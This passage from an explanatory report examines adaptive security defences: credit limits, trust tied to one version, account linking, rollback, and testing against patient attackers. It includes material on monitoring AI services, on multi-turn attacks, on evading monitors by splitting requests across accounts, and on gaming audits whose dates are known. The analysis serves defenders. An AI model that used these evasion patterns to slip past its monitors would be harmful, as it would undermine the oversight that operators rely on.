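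The limit has to apply to the total credit available to an identity across all its accounts. Members of the New Jersey ring used three or four cards per invented person, so separate limits of $2,400 on four cards would have exposed lenders to $9,600 in losses. The loss on each card can double if the lender restores credit before a payment clears and the payment then bounces. Lenders would need to share information about total borrowing and wait for payments to clear before restoring credit.

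The cost of maintaining an identity can also fall. If AI cut the upkeep to $10 a month, the same identity would cost $270, and a $2,400 limit would again leave a large profit. Lenders could lower the limit further or make identities more expensive by requiring deposits and stricter identity checks. Those measures would most hurt honest people without savings or official documents.

For a marketplace, the equivalent is a limit on the value of orders that a seller has been paid for but not yet delivered. It does not restrict the seller's total sales, but honest sellers have to wait for their money.

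A thief who takes over someone else's account has put little effort into building its history, so a payment limit reduces the loss without removing the motive. A limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each payment or to a running total. Romance fraud victims make 11 payments averaging about £680, so a limit of £1,000 per payment would stop few of these. A limit on the total sent to any new recipient could stop more, though it would also delay some house deposits and builders' bills.

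Limits of this kind work poorly for software. After two years of work on XZ Utils, one attacker could have gained access to a large share of the world's Linux servers, and that harm would have far exceeded any realistic cost of establishing an identity. Releasing each update to a few users first would reduce the initial damage, but only if somebody noticed the problem before the wider release. That might not happen in time, since the backdoored browser extensions ran for more than a year.

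### Trust for one version and one kind of action

A good record is better evidence about the thing that earned it than about anything else. So Windows SmartScreen ties an unsigned program's reputation to the exact file, and Utah requires a separate record of 250 renewals for each group of drugs that Doctronic's AI handles.

These examples show how the rule works, but neither is a controlled test of how many attacks it stops. Its drawbacks are easier to see, since honest developers have to rebuild their reputation after every release, including urgent security fixes. If Doctronic's list had ten groups of drugs, physicians would have to check 2,500 renewals instead of 250.

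Keeping software at a fixed version also doesn't guarantee that its behavior stays the same, because it can download new instructions, as the browser extensions did. An operator still needs to watch what the software does.

The same principle applies to the size of an action. A lender could raise a customer's limit in small steps and look for other evidence before a large increase. An honest customer who suddenly needs a large loan would have to wait.

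### Linking accounts

If an attacker can start again under a new name, the operator needs to connect the old record with the new one. The grouping monitor for AI services did this using similarities between requests, and in one test it caught about a fifth more attacks than a standard monitor at the same false alarm rate. It can't help if nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's accounts from honest ones.

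Sun and colleagues point out that splitting one attacker's requests between records can let the attack through, and merging strangers' requests can make innocent people look dangerous. For example, students in one university building may share an internet connection and ask related questions for the same course. Stronger links, such as verified identities, make both errors less common but reduce privacy and access.

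A provider can sometimes control how people use the results instead of finding out who they are. Sun and colleagues mention authorising use for limited purposes and controlling where generated code runs. A provider that runs the code on its own machines can see what the combined program does. This doesn't help with answers that a user can copy down, and honest developers may not want their work tied to one company's machines.

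### Automatic return to a safe state

When prevention fails, an operator can restore an earlier version of the defence or bring back full checking. The centroid detector's false-alarm brake has the strongest support, from a proof and a test on web traffic. Utah's acne pilot has a simpler version, in which a severe adverse event sends every prescription back to physicians.

Restoring a saved state undoes an attack only if the state was saved before the attack began. A network monitor that keeps only last week's baseline can't undo three weeks of poisoning, and a bank would need records from before a two-month theft. Keeping several old copies takes little storage, but a very old one may no longer fit honest behaviour.

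Returning to full checking also requires enough staff. If a physician is reviewing a 10% sample, going back to every prescription suddenly means ten times as many reviews. Patients may face long delays unless the company pays for spare capacity that it rarely uses. An attacker may even trigger the return to overwhelm the staff, as in one of the ConfGuard tests.

### Testing against a patient attacker

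People usually judge a defence by the share of harmful events it detects, but this can favour the defence that allows greater losses. Suppose one defence catches 10% of abuses and limits each to $100, while another catches 50% but allows up to $5,000 each. An attacker who continues until caught gets away with an average of nine abuses against the first, worth up to $900 in total, and one against the second, worth up to $5,000.

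A more useful test simulates a patient attacker who knows the rules and measures the total harm before the defence stops the attack. In Kloft and Laskov's method for calculating this, the tester describes how the defence learns, states what the attacker knows and can control, finds the attacker's best plan, and works out how much that plan achieves. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because a security device should stay safe even if its workings become public, but passwords and random selections can stay secret.

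*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It simulates a company that overstates a performance figure by five percentage points in some or all of 12 reports. To measure harm, the table multiplies the overstatement in each unaudited report by the 1,000 people that report covers, then adds up the results.

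| Audit policy | Company that cheats every time: detected after | Harm | Company that avoids expected audits: detected after | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four audits on known dates | 2 rounds | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Two audits on known dates, then constant audits after a suspicious result | 4 rounds | 200 | Never | 500 |
| Four audits on secret random dates | 1.3 rounds | 400 | 2.1 rounds | 257 |

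The policy that reacts to suspicion results in the least harm when the company is careless, but the most when the company knows the audit dates, because it starts with fewer audits and nothing suspicious prompts more. Testing only against careless cheats would therefore lead to choosing the wrong policy. When the dates were secret, the company could only guess them, and the auditor caught it in every run.

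Harm is still high with secret audit dates because detection had no consequences in the simulation. If the auditor had stopped the careless company at the first finding, harm would have averaged about 65 instead of 400. A test should therefore include the response to detection as well as detection itself.

A test should also let the attacker wait, buy new accounts and return after a ban, at realistic prices and over a fixed period such as a year. Running the same attack against a copy of the defence that never adapts would show how much of the harm comes from conditioning and how much from ordinary evasion. The bank fraud studies lacked this comparison. Testers should also subtract what the attacker could have done without the system. Brown and colleagues do this for AI misuse by comparing an attacker's success with that of a weak, unguarded model working alone.

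The test should also include honest users, both newcomers and people whose habits are changing. The comparison cases must resemble the attacks in irrelevant features such as length. Mishra and colleagues describe a set of test conversations in which every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so a program could have told them apart perfectly by counting messages. Their own test used conversations of equal length and recorded how many turns passed before detection.

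A simulated attacker can reveal a weakness but can't prove that none remains, because a cleverer attacker may find a better plan. Burnat and Davidson's simulated companies, for example, follow fixed strategies and don't learn. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments therefore can't establish security, so they calculate upper limits. Such limits exist only for simple defences. For complex ones, the best available evidence comes from persistent human testers, like the six people who spent two months attacking the grouping monitor.

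### The case for relaxing

A defence that never relaxes can catch fewer attacks than one that does, because the people who respond to its alarms get tired. If an operator doubles random checks from 5% to 10% of actions, and the extra work rushes reviewers so that they spot 30% of the abuses they check instead of 80%, the chance of catching each abuse falls from 4% to 3%. Axelsson's warning that operators stop trusting a device with too many false alarms supports this, as does the failure of twice-weekly inspections in Chile.

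A defence that never adapts isn't stable either. Legitimate traffic on the Abilene network changed so much over six months that a detector fitted to the first week would have become unreliable even without an attack. Staff would then have to ignore many alarms or raise the threshold by hand, and either choice relaxes the defence for everybody.

A system that never relaxes also shuts out honest newcomers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for accounts and ten are fraudsters. A rule that stops all ten but wrongly rejects 5% of the others turns away about 50 honest people. Many of them may be young, recently arrived in the country or new to online selling, and they can't build a good record without an account. A system that relaxes as users build a record can accept newcomers with low limits and use those records to identify the reliable ones.

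*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) models an employer who chooses how to monitor a worker over time. In the arrangement that best sustains effort, the worker's job becomes more secure over time, and the signals that lead to dismissal become rarer but more precise. This depends on the worker having a job worth keeping. An attacker with a $20 account has no such stake, so the result supports relaxing monitoring for established employees much more than for anonymous users.

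A system can also save effort by varying its strictness according to what an identity could damage. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested ways to protect a service that decides which AI agents may contact each other, in case somebody takes over part of the service. The strongest protection makes several computers agree on each decision, and it cut the service's capacity for common requests to about 1% of normal. Capacity stayed at about 95% of normal with monitoring and about 85% with auditing, but neither prevents every attack.

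Laws and colleagues therefore also built a mixed system that reserves the strongest protection for the most privileged agents. Its response times were as low as twice the normal level. An attacker can't weaken this protection by behaving well for a year, because the protection depends on the agent's powers, not its record. The operator still has to classify every agent correctly and reclassify it whenever it gains new powers.
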